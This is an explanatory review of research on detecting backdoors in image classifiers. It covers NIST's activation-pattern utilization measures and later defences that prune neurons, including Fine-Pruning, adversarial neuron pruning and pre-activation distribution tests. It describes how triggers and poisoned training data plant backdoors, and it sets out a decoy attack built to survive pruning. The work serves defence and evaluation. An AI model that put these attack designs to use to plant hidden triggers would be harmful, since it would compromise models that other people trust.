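NIST's first experiments used networks small enough to inspect on a screen. In *Scientific Calculator for Designing Trojan Detectors in Neural Networks*, Bajcsy, Schaub and Majurski (2020) extended TensorFlow Playground, a web page where users train a small fully connected network to separate orange dots from blue ones. Their version could also store networks and datasets, plant backdoors and count activation patterns, all within seconds. The paper's journal version is *Designing Trojan Detectors in Neural Networks Using Interactive Simulations* (Bajcsy, Schaub and Majurski, 2021).

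The dots lay in a plane in one of four arrangements: a circle, Gaussian clusters, an exclusive-or pattern, or a spiral. To plant a backdoor, which they called a trojan, the researchers put a patch of dots of one colour inside a region of the other. They designed nine kinds of trojan, which differed in shape, size and location, and in the number of patches per class and per connected region.

A dot inside a trojan patch triggers the backdoor by its position alone, without an added mark such as the yellow square on a stop sign.

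To compare clean and backdoored networks, the researchers used networks with six hidden layers of eight units each. The inputs were a dot's two coordinates, their squares and their product. The units used the tanh function, whose outputs run from −1 to 1, so zero is the midpoint. Each layer had 256 possible patterns.

Bajcsy and colleagues sorted these patterns by what they indicated about a layer. If dots of both colours produce the same pattern, the layer may have too few units or contribute nothing to separating the classes. The layer may have spare units if one class produces several patterns or if some patterns never occur. In one network, several first-layer patterns encoded the blue class, and removing two of that layer's units did not change the accuracy.

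### A different reference for the divergence

The simulations used an earlier version of the divergence, with a different reference distribution. It allots each class an equal share of the possible patterns. With m classes, each class gets n/m patterns, and the divergence becomes

divergence = log₂ (n/m) − H

For eight units and two classes, this divergence is 7 − H bits. In the two-unit example, classes A and B each get two patterns and produce both equally often, so each class's divergence is 0 bits under this definition and 1 bit under the later one.

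A Kullback-Leibler divergence with this reference requires deciding which patterns belong to which class, and it is undefined if a class produces a pattern not assigned to it. Bajcsy and colleagues skipped this step to save computation and applied the same reference probability, m/n, to every pattern that occurred. Their modified divergence can therefore be negative. A class that produces all four patterns of a two-unit layer equally often scores 1 − 2 = −1 bit, which they interpret as a sign that the layer is too small.

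The shortcut also hides overlap between classes. If A and B both produced 00 and 01, each would still score 0, the same as an ideal encoding. The researchers acknowledged that assigning patterns to classes matters for poorly trained networks, but assumed that theirs had trained properly.

They checked that the measure behaved as they expected on clean data. The divergence fell when they added noise to the dots and rose when they added units to a layer.

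### Detecting a backdoor from two networks

Bajcsy and colleagues reasoned that encoding two classes plus a backdoor takes more capacity than encoding two classes alone. A class that contains a trojan patch should then produce more varied patterns and have a lower divergence. To test this, they trained clean and backdoored networks until each was close to 100 per cent accurate on its own training dots, then ran clean dots through both. For every layer and class they calculated

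Δ = divergence in the clean network − divergence in the backdoored network

A positive Δ means the class's patterns are more varied in the backdoored network. The detector uses the values for the two colours together, with a threshold to allow for ordinary variation. A positive value for blue and a negative value for orange indicate that the backdoor changes the label from blue to orange.

The researchers reported results for four of the nine trojans, which they numbered T1 to T9. Values are in bits.

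| Trojan | Δ for blue | Δ for orange | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 and T2 | above 0.454 | below −0.702 | blue to orange |
| T8 | above 0.48 | below −0.769 | blue to orange |
| T9 (spiral) | above −0.034 | above 0.035 | probably in both classes |

The detector gave the right direction for T1 and T2, which were orange patches in a blue region. T2 was 2.25 times as large as T1, and its differences were larger by similar factors (2.37 for blue and 2.24 for orange). This supports the idea that the patches caused the differences, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

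The capacity argument explains only the values for the blue class. Utilization fell for the orange class, so the backdoor did not simply make activation patterns more varied across the whole network.

The result for T9 is much weaker, with bounds so close to zero that they are hardly evidence of a backdoor. The researchers attributed the small differences to the spiral, which is harder to learn and left the clean network with less unused capacity. They thought the trojan was probably in both classes, but their interpretation also included the part of the detector's diagram marked "not detectable".

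### Variation between training runs

Bajcsy and colleagues also measured how much the divergence varies without a backdoor, as a standard deviation averaged over layers and classes. Drawing new dots from the same arrangement gave about 0.1 bits. Retraining the network from a new random start gave up to about 0.46. (Untrained networks varied five to eight times as much as retrained ones.)

The weakest blue difference for T1 and T2, 0.454 bits, is about one retraining standard deviation (0.46 bits). But a comparison between two separately trained networks includes the variation of both. If they vary independently, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.46 × √2, or 0.65 bits. Assuming a normal distribution, two clean networks would differ by more than 0.454 bits nearly half the time, and by more than 0.702 bits over a quarter of the time.

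This calculation may be too pessimistic, because 0.46 is roughly the upper limit across the four arrangements and the simpler ones may vary less. The differences for the two colours also had opposite signs, as the detector requires. Still, a reliable test would compare many clean networks with many backdoored ones and report the detector's false-alarm rate. Bajcsy and colleagues did not report one, though they recognized that networks can encode the same data in several ways and that a detector has to allow for this statistically.

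They chose the Kullback-Leibler divergence partly because it can be calculated for a single network, whereas the alternative they considered, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares two. But the detector they tested still needed a clean network trained for the same task, which a buyer with one suspect model would not have. They raised the option of clustering the measurements from many networks and looking for the clean group.

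The test data may also have made detection easier than it would be with images. A clean set of dots already contains the trigger, because it includes blue dots where the trojan patch would be, whereas clean photographs of stop signs do not normally contain the attacker's yellow square. The trigger's presence in the clean dots is presumably why the researchers noted that a backdoored network might fall short of 100 per cent accuracy on them.

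In the simulations, class information was spread over several layers, so the researchers concluded that a detector must compare all of them. The last layers carried less information about the backdoor. The researchers suggested that this is because those layers make the final decision, which should look normal on clean data. They also suggested that a detector could give those layers less weight.

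### Layers with more patterns than images

An eight-unit layer has so few possible patterns that a modest set of dots can cover a large share of them. In a wide layer, the number of images limits how many patterns can be observed. Schaub and Hotaling trained networks with 2 to 1,024 units per layer on the MNIST digits. When they passed the 60,000 training images through a large fully connected layer, each image produced a different pattern.

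If each of 60,000 images produces its own activation pattern, the entropy is log₂ 60,000, or 15.9 bits, whatever the images show. In a layer of 1,024 units, that is a normalized entropy of 1.6 per cent. Two classes with the same number of images would then have the same utilization, and so would a clean and a backdoored network.

In *Assessing Efficiency in Artificial Neural Networks*, the journal version of the same research, Schaub and Hotaling (2023) found that normalized entropy generally fell as a layer got wider, and that changing one layer's width affected the values in others. Batch normalization raised the network-wide average in 59 per cent of the fully connected designs and 74 per cent of the convolutional ones. A difference in utilization between two models can come from their architecture, so a test for backdoors has to hold the architecture constant.

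Convolutional layers partly make up for the shortage of images, because each image contributes a pattern at every position. However, those patterns are not independent samples, since neighbouring positions in an image often look alike.

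## Traffic-sign classifiers with and without a backdoor

After the dot patterns, the NIST researchers measured utilization in full-sized traffic-sign classifiers and first reported the results in the 2022 paper that defined the three utilization measures. *Explaining poisoned AI models* (Bajcsy, Cardone and colleagues, 2025) later presented the work as a method with three levels (whole networks, groups of layers and single layers) and reported differences at every level. In the most detailed comparison, however, the trigger was a colour filter, which changes the whole image and would probably change a clean network's activations too.

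### Two collections of models

The main collection consists of 108 trained models across three architectures. Each model distinguishes 75 or 95 classes of traffic sign and has a filter trigger, a polygon trigger or no trigger. The researchers trained each configuration three times to see how much utilization varied between training runs.

A polygon trigger is a coloured shape on the sign itself. NIST's *image-classification-aug2020*, the documentation for an earlier set of traffic-sign models, lists five Instagram-style filters: Gotham, Nashville, Kelvin, Lomo and Toaster. Kelvin, which the NIST researchers examined most closely, reduces an image's colours to earthy greens, browns and oranges.

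In the models with a trigger, half the images carried it. The earlier documentation defines "trigger fraction" as the percentage of the target class's images that are poisoned, and sets it between 1 and 50 per cent. If the figure for the 108 models has the same meaning, it equals the highest trigger fraction in the earlier set. A backdoor trained on far fewer triggered images might leave weaker traces.

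The researchers made every image by placing a picture of a real or simulated sign on a frame from a street video and varying the cropping, viewing angle and blending. This let them produce 2,500 training images of a single sign, many more than most photograph collections contain for one class.

The second collection is much smaller, with four 17-class ResNet101 models from the TrojAI Challenge, a competition to detect backdoored models.

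| Model | Type | Triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 142 | Clean | None |
| 235 | Backdoored | Kelvin filter |
| 150 | Backdoored | Gotham filter and Lomo filter |
| 250 | Backdoored | Red polygon with nine sides and turquoise polygon with four |

These models came from the fourth round of the challenge, for which the organizers made the triggers subtler. According to *Round4 Is Now Live* (TrojAI, 2020), a model could now have several triggers at once, and a trigger could take effect only under a further condition. The four models belong to a holdout set, which NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* describes as 288 adversarially trained models, half of them backdoored. Adversarial training trains a network on images that an algorithm has altered to mislead it, so that the network learns to resist such changes.

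### Class encodings and fingerprints

To measure a whole network, the researchers placed a probe after each of its operations, such as a convolution, a batch normalization, a ReLU or a pooling step. ResNet101 has 286 probes. They ran the images of one class through the network, recorded the activation patterns at every probe, and calculated one utilization value per probe. This list of 286 values is the class encoding.

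A model's fingerprint is the table of class encodings for all its classes. A ResNet101 fingerprint has 286 values per class, which makes 4,862 values for 17 classes and 27,170 for 95. Each row shows how varied one class's activation patterns are throughout the network, and each column shows how the classes differ at one probe.

Utilization does not depend on the order of the channels, so researchers can compare the fingerprints of two replicates cell by cell, although equal values can come from different patterns.

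The 286 values are also not independent measurements. A ReLU's output is above zero exactly where its input was, so probes before and after it record the same on/off patterns and give the same utilization. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small area, so its output is on wherever any value in that area is above zero, and its patterns also follow from those of the previous step. When a backdoored model differs from a clean one at several neighbouring probes, those probes may all be recording the same difference.

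Bajcsy and colleagues expected the fingerprints to reveal backdoors, based on the same capacity argument they had made for the dot networks. They also pointed to the success of pruning as a defence. If removing part of a network eliminates a backdoor, the backdoor must depend on that part.

### Utilization values missing from the clean model

The four ResNet101 models had learned different signs against different backgrounds, so class 5 in one model was a different sign from class 5 in another. The fingerprints therefore couldn't be compared cell by cell, so the researchers pooled all the values in each fingerprint and looked at their distribution.

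The four distributions were roughly the same overall. But the backdoored models had utilization values (apparently percentages of the maximum possible entropy) between 16.0 and 18.0, between 18.5 and 19.0, and between 29.5 and 31.5, while the clean model had none in these ranges. The values in the two lower ranges came from the network's first four operations: the first convolution, its batch normalization, the ReLU and the max pooling. Because these steps are consecutive and at least two of them give identical patterns, they amount to one location.

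In all three backdoored models, the probes layer1.2.conv2 and layer1.2.bn2 had values in the highest range. ResNet101 groups its convolutions into blocks of three and its blocks into four stages. The name layer1.2.conv2 refers to the second convolution in the third block of the first stage (block numbers start at 0), and bn2 is the batch normalization that follows it. In the model with polygon triggers, the second convolution of the previous block also had values in this range.

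The result is weak evidence of a backdoor because it comes from only one clean model and three backdoored ones. If backdoors had no effect on utilization and one of the four models happened to lack a certain range, that model would be the clean one a quarter of the time. The researchers also found the ranges by looking at the distributions, not by predicting them beforehand, and anyone who examines enough ranges will find some that one model lacks.

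An empty range also doesn't show whether the backdoored models used those layers more or less than the clean model did. The clean model has a utilization value for each class at layer1.2.conv2. If none of these values lies between 29.5 and 31.5, each must be above or below that range, and only values below it would support the capacity argument.

The four models may differ in other ways that affect utilization. NIST's *image-classification-dec2020* says that models in the third round of the challenge were adversarially trained with one of two algorithms, at one of three attack strengths, with one of two shares of batches attacked. One of the algorithms could also run for four different numbers of steps, which makes 30 possible combinations. If the fourth round kept this design, the clean model's adversarial training may also have differed from that of the other three. The second round's design,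 which the third round inherited, also varied the size of the signs and the amount of rain and fog.

A larger comparison was possible because the holdout set contains 144 clean models, though their architectures vary. Measuring several clean ResNet101 models would show whether the empty ranges are typical of clean models or peculiar to model 142. Bajcsy and colleagues drew a modest conclusion, using the ranges to decide which parts of the network to examine next.

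### A change across neighbouring layers

The researchers then compared the values in one class encoding across neighbouring layers. They drew the networks as diagrams of connected operations and coloured each operation by its utilization, from dark blue for 1 per cent to dark red for 31 per cent. Similar clean classes had similar sequences of high and low values.

The Kelvin filter disrupted this sequence. For class 25 of a ResNet101 classifier, the researchers compared an encoding from clean images with two encodings from triggered images, each from a different backdoored replicate. The encodings from triggered images lacked the usual relation between the second and third blocks of the first stage, and their utilization from the first convolution to the max pooling was about 10 points lower.

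A drop of 10 points is too large to dismiss as variation between training runs, since the standard deviation between replicates was at most 1.34 points. The researchers attribute it to the filter, which reduces the number of colours in the images and so produces fewer different activation patterns. This explanation doesn't depend on a backdoor, because the first layer of a clean network would also receive less varied input from Kelvin-filtered images. The first convolution works directly on the pixels, before the network has combined them into anything like a sign or a trigger.

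The drop in utilization also fits poorly with the capacity argument, which implies that storing a hidden class should raise utilization somewhere in the network. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because the argument is about what a model has learned, while the drop is about which images it received. Testing the argument would require showing the same clean images to a clean model and a backdoored one, as in the experiments with dots.

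The comparison for class 25 leaves some doubt even about what changed. If the clean encoding came from a clean model, both the model and the images differ between the two sides. If it came from a backdoored model, only the images differ, but it is still unclear how a clean model would have responded to the filter. The researchers also judged the change in pattern by eye, which they named as a limitation.

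### Patterns for one sign in one layer

The most detailed results concern layer1.2.conv2, the layer that had stood out among the four models, and a sign that the researchers call "STOP pedestrian crossing". The layer has 64 channels, each with a map of 56 × 56 positions, so one image produces 3,136 activation patterns of 64 digits each. The researchers recorded the patterns for 2,500 clean images of the sign and 2,500 with the Kelvin filter, which gave 7.84 million patterns for each set.

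| | Clean images | Triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns recorded, with repeats | 7,840,000 | 7,840,000 |
| Distinct patterns | 5,366,576 | 3,734,889 |
| Distinct patterns as a share of those recorded | 68% | 48% |
| Utilization (normalized entropy) | 33% | 30.6% |

The triggered images produced 30 per cent fewer distinct patterns, and their utilization was 2.4 points lower. Both changes are consistent with the network distinguishing less between recoloured images.

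Next, the researchers looked for patterns that occurred more than 100 times in a set of images and marked their positions in red. In the clean images, they were in the sky, on parts of the road without shadows, and in several clusters inside the sign. In the triggered images, the frequent patterns followed the earthy colours, which merged regions with different meanings, such as sky, road and the interior of the sign.

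Only 35 patterns were frequent in both sets, and they occurred at almost no position on the sign. The few shared positions in the example images were on a yellowish tree and on the red rim of a sign. From this, Bajcsy and colleagues concluded that a backdoored model has "completely independent" activation patterns for clean and triggered images of the same sign, even though the two look very similar to people.

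That conclusion holds only if both sets of images passed through the same model. Patterns from two separately trained networks would hardly match in any case, because their channels do not correspond. Within one backdoored model, the small overlap shows that the filter changes most of the frequent patterns, but not that the backdoor causes the change.

The overlap is small partly because two patterns count as the same only if all 64 digits agree. If the filter gave each digit an independent 5 per cent chance of changing, fewer than 4 per cent of the patterns would stay the same (0.95⁶⁴ is about 0.037). An exact comparison could therefore find little in common even if only about three digits in 64 changed and the features behind the patterns were largely intact. Counting the digits that differ between two patterns would be a less strict test. The patterns that survived may come from images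 whose colours were already close to those the filter produces, as the yellowish tree's were.

The clean and triggered images were not matched pairs, either. If the researchers had used the same 2,500 composites with and without the filter, they could have followed each position from one version to the other. With separate sets, some differences may come from different streets, skies or sign positions. These differences should mostly average out in the total number of patterns, but they matter more for the overlap. Two separate sets of clean images would not share all their frequent patterns either, and the number they did share would be a natural baseline for the 35.

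A class encoding describes the scenes in which a sign appears as well as the sign, because utilization counts patterns from all positions equally, including the many that have little to do with the sign, such as those that show only road or sky. In the earlier set of models that NIST documented, signs took up between 20 and 80 per cent of the background, so the scenery could cover up to four times the area of the sign. Bajcsy and colleagues noted that the common patterns came from both foreground and background, and cited evidence that networks use both to classify.

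One published count also needs checking. The figure 3,633 appears in two tables of the 2022 paper, for different sets of images. This could be a coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely, and it could be in either table.

### The ceiling on utilization

As in other wide layers, the number of images limits how high utilization can be. The maximum entropy in layer1.2.conv2 is 64 bits, but 7.84 million recorded patterns cannot have an entropy above

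log₂ 7,840,000 = 22.9 bits

even if all of them are different. Normalized entropy therefore cannot exceed 22.9/64, or about 36 per cent. The value of 33 for clean images looks as if the sign used a third of the layer's capacity, but it is already 92 per cent of the most that anyone could have measured. The value for triggered images is 86 per cent of it.

The ceiling varies greatly within one network. The following values assume 2,500 images and the usual input size of 224 × 224 pixels.

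| Part of ResNet101 | Channels | Positions | Highest measurable entropy | Highest possible utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 64 | 112 × 112 | 24.9 bits | 38.9% |
| layer1.2.conv2 | 64 | 56 × 56 | 22.9 bits | 35.8% |
| layer1.2.conv3 | 256 | 56 × 56 | 22.9 bits | 8.9% |
| layer4.2.conv3 | 2,048 | 7 × 7 | 16.9 bits | 0.8% |

Much of the contrast between red and blue in the researchers' diagrams may come from these limits. The convolution layer1.2.conv3 comes right after layer1.2.conv2 and has the same number of positions, but its utilization cannot exceed 9 per cent because it has four times as many channels. Early layers look heavily used and late layers look almost empty, whatever the network has learned. Comparing classes or models at the same probe avoids this problem if the number of images is the same.

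A difference in the number of images can look like an effect. In a 64-channel layer, a difference of 2.4 points is about 1.5 bits. If every image produces a new pattern in that layer, using about a third as many images would lower the entropy by the same amount.

The researchers used 2,500 images on each side, so the ceiling did not create the gap between 33 and 30.6, though it may have made the gap smaller than it would be with more data. The 7.84 million recordings for the clean images contained 5.37 million distinct patterns, so at least 2.9 million patterns occurred only once. More images would therefore almost certainly reveal new patterns, and the measured entropy is lower than the entropy of the layer's output over all possible images of the sign. This shortfall is probably larger for the clean images, because their patterns repeat less.

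The smaller number of distinct patterns among triggered images accounts for only 0.8 points of the 2.4-point gap in utilization. If all 5,366,576 clean patterns had been equally common, utilization would have been 34.9 per cent. The same calculation for the 3,734,889 triggered patterns gives 34.1 per cent. The rest of the gap arises because the triggered images were concentrated more heavily on a few common patterns. This agrees with the large areas of similar colour that the researchers saw in their maps.

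The researchers knew that utilization depends on the amount of data, and stated that it never falls as the number of training images grows. This is true for the share of patterns used, but normalized entropy can fall when the additional images mostly repeat an already common pattern.

They also estimated how many classes this layer could represent by dividing the 2⁶⁴ possible patterns by 7.84 million patterns per class, which gives about 2.35 trillion traffic signs. The calculation assumes that every class needs its own patterns at every position, although images of different signs can contain the same sky. It also assumes that every combination of 64 digits can occur, but a trained layer's weights may make many impossible. The result shows how large the space of patterns is, but gives little information about what the layer could learn to distinguish.

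### Variation between replicates

In the 108 models, the standard deviation of utilization between replicates reached 1.34 points. The gap of 2.4 points in layer1.2.conv2 is less than twice that. If the values of 33 and 30.6 came from two separately trained models, their difference would have a standard deviation of 1.9 points, using the same calculation as for the dot networks. A gap of at least 2.4 points would then arise by chance about one time in five.

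This calculation is cautious, because 1.34 is the highest value and the layer in question may vary less. It also does not apply if both values came from the same model, as the researchers' conclusion implies, because random differences between training runs could not then explain why one set of images gave a lower value than the other. Replicates would instead show whether the drop recurs. A drop of about 2.4 points in all three would be convincing evidence of a stable effect.

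Three replicates give only a rough idea of the variation. If utilization is normally distributed, a 95 per cent confidence interval for a standard deviation calculated from three values runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it. The highest of many such estimates is also likely to be too high. So 1.34 is a reason not to read much into differences of one or two points, but it can't serve as a precise threshold for detecting backdoors. The 10-point drop at the start of the network is less likely to be due to variation between replicates.

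### Filtered images in a clean model

The NIST researchers define clean and backdoored models by how each labels images with and without the trigger, and a clean model must label triggered images correctly. But their comparisons of utilization and patterns don't include a clean model given triggered images, so readers can't tell how much of the total effect comes from the filter itself.

That effect can be large. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Recognizing Instagram Filtered Images with Feature De-stylization*, applied 20 Instagram filters to ImageNet photographs and gave them to a ResNet50 trained on unfiltered images. Its average accuracy fell from 76.13 to 67.22 per cent. The Gotham filter lowered accuracy by 21.13 points and the Toaster filter by 29.03. Even the 1977 filter, which changes the colours only slightly, lowered it by about 5 points.

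The same researchers measured how far the filters shifted the features in the network's last group of convolutional layers. The filters that caused the largest shifts, among them Toaster, Gotham and Lord Kelvin, also reduced accuracy the most. The experiment involved no backdoor. Unlike NIST's experiment, it measured a late part of the network and compared features by a divergence measure instead of counting activation patterns. NIST's Kelvin filter may also not be identical to Instagram's Lord Kelvin. Still, the results make it hard to assume that a clean traffic-sign classifier would have kept the same activation patterns under the filter.

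Wu and colleagues also reversed part of the damage by adding a small network that rescales and shifts each channel. Accuracy on filtered images improved although the original weights stayed the same, so much of the filter's effect must be a change in the scale and level of whole channels. This suggests how a filter could disturb on/off patterns in particular, because a change in level moves some outputs across zero and flips their digits in the activation pattern. If a channel's outputs at three positions are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1, its digits are 1, 1 and 0. Lowering all three by 0.3 gives −0.1, 0.2 and −0.4, and the digits become 0, 1 and 0, though the channel still ranks the positions in the same order. When this happens in several of 64 channels at once, few complete patterns stay the same.

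NIST's models may be less sensitive to filters than this ResNet50 was, since a traffic-sign model must label filtered signs correctly to meet the researchers' definition of clean. A filter could still change a clean model's early activations without changing the label, because later layers can correct for the difference.

Running the same Kelvin-filtered signs through clean replicates with the same architecture and classes would be a simple way to get the missing measurement. If utilization in layer1.2.conv2 also fell by about 2.4 points and about 35 frequent patterns remained, the filter alone would account for the published result. If clean models changed much less, the remaining difference would be evidence for a backdoor.

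Polygon triggers would make a cleaner test. According to the second round's documentation, they cover 2 to 25 per cent of the image, so the researchers could look separately at the positions in an early layer that the polygon affects. Later layers combine information from larger areas, so the polygon's effect could spread further there.

### Computing cost and access to images

Measuring a single class meant running 2,500 images through a ResNet101 with 286 probes, which took 24.46 minutes on average and used 140.6 gigabytes of memory on an NVIDIA Titan RTX graphics card. At that speed, computing the encodings for 75 classes would take almost 31 hours. The researchers estimated that the TrojAI collections involve roughly 100,000 images per model and 1,000 model fingerprints. A single card would need nearly two years to process them if every model were as slow as this one.

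They planned to reduce the computation by using fewer images per class and extrapolating to the full number, placing fewer probes, and simplifying how they calculated the divergence. Removing duplicate probes loses no information. Using fewer images is riskier because it lowers the maximum possible utilization, and the extrapolation would have to be accurate to within a point or so to preserve differences as small as the one in layer1.2.conv2.

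Bajcsy and colleagues suggested that changes in utilization could become a coarse indicator of tampering. They did not report how often such an indicator would miss a backdoor or flag a clean model. They held that explaining a model this way requires access to the trained model and to its training and test images.

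## Units that respond to the trigger

Utilization is one number for a whole layer, so it can't be used to identify which units carry a backdoor. Other researchers have searched for these units directly, usually to prune them (remove them permanently) and keep the rest of the network. Their methods rest on different assumptions about where a backdoor lies.

### Units that stay quiet on clean images

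In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) assumed that a backdoor uses a network's spare capacity. In a face classifier and a speech classifier, they found neurons that responded only to the trigger, like those in the BadNets sign classifier. A unit that outputs almost nothing on clean inputs contributes little to ordinary classification, so a defender can remove it with little loss of accuracy, even without knowing the trigger.

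The defender runs clean inputs through the network, averages each unit's activation in the last convolutional layer, and removes units one at a time, from least to most active. The defender stops when accuracy on clean inputs has fallen by a set amount. Liu and colleagues tried this on three backdoors. A pair of sunglasses made a face classifier identify anyone as one target person, a noise pattern made a speech classifier label a spoken digit as the next digit up, and a Post-it note made a traffic sign classifier mistake one sign for another.

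The pruning had roughly three phases. It first removed units that neither clean nor triggered inputs activated, which had no effect. It then removed units that only triggered inputs activated, and the attack success rate fell sharply. After that, it began removing units needed to classify clean inputs. Stopping once clean accuracy had dropped by 4 per cent lowered attack success from 99 to 0 per cent for faces, from 77 to 13 per cent for speech and from 98 to 35 per cent for signs.

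The collapse came only after 68 to 82 per cent of the layer's units had been removed. Many of those units were inactive on every input, so the backdoor did not necessarily occupy most of the layer.

Liu and colleagues then designed an attack that violates their own assumption. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its quiet units, trains the backdoor into the remaining units, and puts the removed units back with lower biases so that they stay quiet. A defender who prunes quiet units removes only the ones the attacker put back. Clean and triggered inputs activated the same units, which made up about 3 per cent of the layer in the sign network and 15 per cent in the speech network. In the face network, pruning didn't weaken the attack until clean accuracy had fallen below 23 per cent. A backdoor therefore doesn't need units of its own. With ReLU units, it can depend on how strongly a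 unit responds instead of whether it responds.

Fine-pruning, the defence that gave the paper its title, follows pruning with a short round of retraining on clean data. Retraining alone barely changes units that are quiet on clean inputs, because those inputs produce almost no gradient for them. Retraining alone left the ordinary speech backdoor with a success rate of 43.5 per cent and the sign backdoor with 92.1 per cent, while fine-pruning reduced these to 2 and 28.8 per cent. Fine-pruning also reduced the decoy attack's success rate to 0 per cent for speech and 36.6 per cent for signs. But retraining changes weights throughout the network, so these results do not show where the backdoor was.

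Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, pruned units with unusually high peak activations rather than those with low activations. In an AlexNet trained on German traffic signs, the trigger raised the highest activation in the last convolutional layer. Removing units with high peaks cut attack success from 81.61 to 48.42 per cent and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. A stricter threshold cut attack success to 42.99 per cent, but accuracy fell from 96.91 to 91.38 per cent. Much of the backdoor's effect evidently came from units with ordinary peaks or from other layers.

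### Units that a small disturbance turns on

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, also expected backdoor units to activate little on clean images, but thought a slight change in the units' weights should activate them. They multiplied each unit's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, and searched for the values of δ and ξ, each at most ε in magnitude, that most increased the classification loss on clean images.

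Suppose a unit's weighted inputs sum to 2.0 and its bias is −2.1. The total is −0.1, so the ReLU outputs 0. With ε = 0.4, the weighted inputs can rise to 2.8 and the bias to −1.26, which gives an output of 1.54. If this unit raises the score of the target class, the network starts to classify clean images as if they had the trigger.

Wu and Wang perturbed one clean and two backdoored ResNet18 models trained on CIFAR-10. The backdoored models made more errors at every perturbation budget, and mostly misclassified images as the target class. The clean model's errors went to a different class.

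To choose which units to prune, the method gives each one a mask between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights, and minimizes

α · L(masked network) + (1 − α) · max L(masked and disturbed network)

where L is the loss on clean images and the maximum is over all disturbances within the budget. The first term protects ordinary accuracy, and the second penalizes units that are easy to set off. With α = 0.2 and 500 clean images, Wu and Wang removed every unit whose mask ended below 0.2. Across six attacks, attack success fell by 96.44 points on average and accuracy by 1.47. Fine-pruning with the same images lowered attack success by 76.33 points.

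Removing more units sometimes left more of the backdoor in place. Against a faint blended trigger, the standard setting removed 233 units and left attack success at 0.46 per cent, while a longer search at the same budget removed 296 units and left it at 31.34 per cent. Wu and Wang explain that a large budget makes many units sensitive, so a thorough search flags too many and can no longer single out those tied to the backdoor.

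### Two peaks in one unit's output

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, begin with a definition based on ablation. They measure the backdoor loss, which is the network's loss on triggered images when scored against the true labels. A unit's sensitivity is

sensitivity = backdoor loss of the full network − backdoor loss without the unit

If removing a unit makes the network label triggered images correctly again, the loss falls and the sensitivity is high. Units whose sensitivity exceeds a chosen threshold count as backdoor neurons. This is the same single-unit ablation used on clean classifiers, but with triggered images, and redundancy can make its results misleading in the same way.

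Calculating the sensitivity requires the trigger, which a defender rarely has, so Zheng and colleagues looked for another sign of backdoor neurons. They recorded each unit's pre-activation, the highest value in its map before the ReLU, because the ReLU would distort the distribution. Over many images, most units' pre-activations roughly follow a bell curve. In a backdoored ResNet18, adding the trigger hardly moved this curve for most units but moved it a long way for backdoor neurons. When clean and triggered images are mixed, a backdoor neuron's distribution has two peaks, or one lopsided peak if the shift is small.

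Take an invented unit in a network trained with a poisoning rate of 10 per cent. On clean images, its pre-activation has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. On triggered images, the mean is 12 and the variance is again 1. For the mixture,

mean = 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3

variance = 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × (12 − 2)² = 10

The first detection method uses differential entropy, which extends entropy to continuous values. Among all distributions with the same variance, the bell curve has the highest differential entropy, so a distribution with two peaks must have less. Zheng and colleagues first rescale every unit to a variance of 1, which gives a bell curve an entropy of 2.05 bits. For the invented unit, the choice between two peaks adds 0.47 bits, and dividing the values by √10 subtracts 1.66, which leaves 0.86 bits. They prune units whose entropy is more than three standard deviations below their layer's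 average for CIFAR-10, or more than four for Tiny ImageNet.

This method needs the poisoned training set. The second needs only the model and a few clean images, and relies on the mean and variance that batch normalization stores for each unit during training. If the training data included triggered images, the stored values describe the mixture. Zheng and colleagues compare them with values from clean images, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two bell curves:

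divergence = ln(s/σ) + (σ² + (μ − m)²) / (2s²) − ½

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation on clean images, and m and s are the stored mean and standard deviation. If the invented unit has one output per image, the result is ln √10 + (1 + 1)/20 − ½ = 0.75 nats (1.08 bits). A unit scores 0 if the trigger doesn't change its output.

Other hypothetical units show what each of the two measures can miss. In these examples, there are ten equally common classes, and a trigger is added to images from all of them.

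| The unit outputs about 12 for | Entropy on mixed images | Divergence from stored values |
|---|---|---|
| No particular images (always about 2) | 2.05 bits | 0 |
| Triggered images | 0.86 bits | 1.08 bits |
| One clean class, with or without the trigger | 0.86 bits | 0 |
| The target class and all triggered images | 0.73 bits | 0.11 bits |

The entropy measure does not distinguish a trigger detector from a detector of one clean class, because both have a second peak containing a tenth of the images. The comparison with stored values does distinguish them, provided the clean sample contains the classes in the usual proportions. But it gives a low score to the unit in the bottom row, which is used for both the target class and the backdoor.

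Batch normalization also averages over every position of a map, whereas the pre-activation is only the map's highest value. Zheng and colleagues note that the two quantities differ. If a small patch changed one position in 64, the divergence of the trigger detector would fall from 1.08 bits to about 0.007. This drop should be smaller in later layers, where each position covers more of the image.

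### Results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet

Zheng and colleagues tested both methods on ResNet18, with a 10 per cent poisoning rate and seven attacks per dataset. Each cell shows CIFAR-10 results as clean accuracy followed by attack success, both in per cent.

| Attack | Before pruning | Entropy | Stored values |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target class | 93.86 / 100.00 | 93.88 / 0.86 | 93.60 / 1.60 |
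| BadNets, each class to the next | 94.60 / 93.89 | 94.49 / 0.61 | 94.25 / 0.72 |
| Correctly labelled poison | 94.99 / 98.83 | 94.42 / 0.91 | 94.14 / 7.03 |
| Geometric warp | 94.11 / 99.67 | 93.79 / 2.80 | 94.05 / 3.39 |
| Blended pattern | 94.17 / 99.62 | 93.67 / 2.24 | 94.17 / 2.71 |
| Reflection | 94.24 / 98.40 | 93.35 / 8.90 | 93.69 / 6.48 |
| Trigger that varies by image | 93.87 / 97.91 | 93.17 / 0.94 | 93.15 / 0.64 |

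Neither method lowered accuracy by more than 0.9 points. In the same tests, the attack success rate after adversarial neuron pruning was 86.22 per cent for the second attack and 26.96 per cent for the reflection attack. After pruning by peak activation, the first attack still succeeded 100 per cent of the time.

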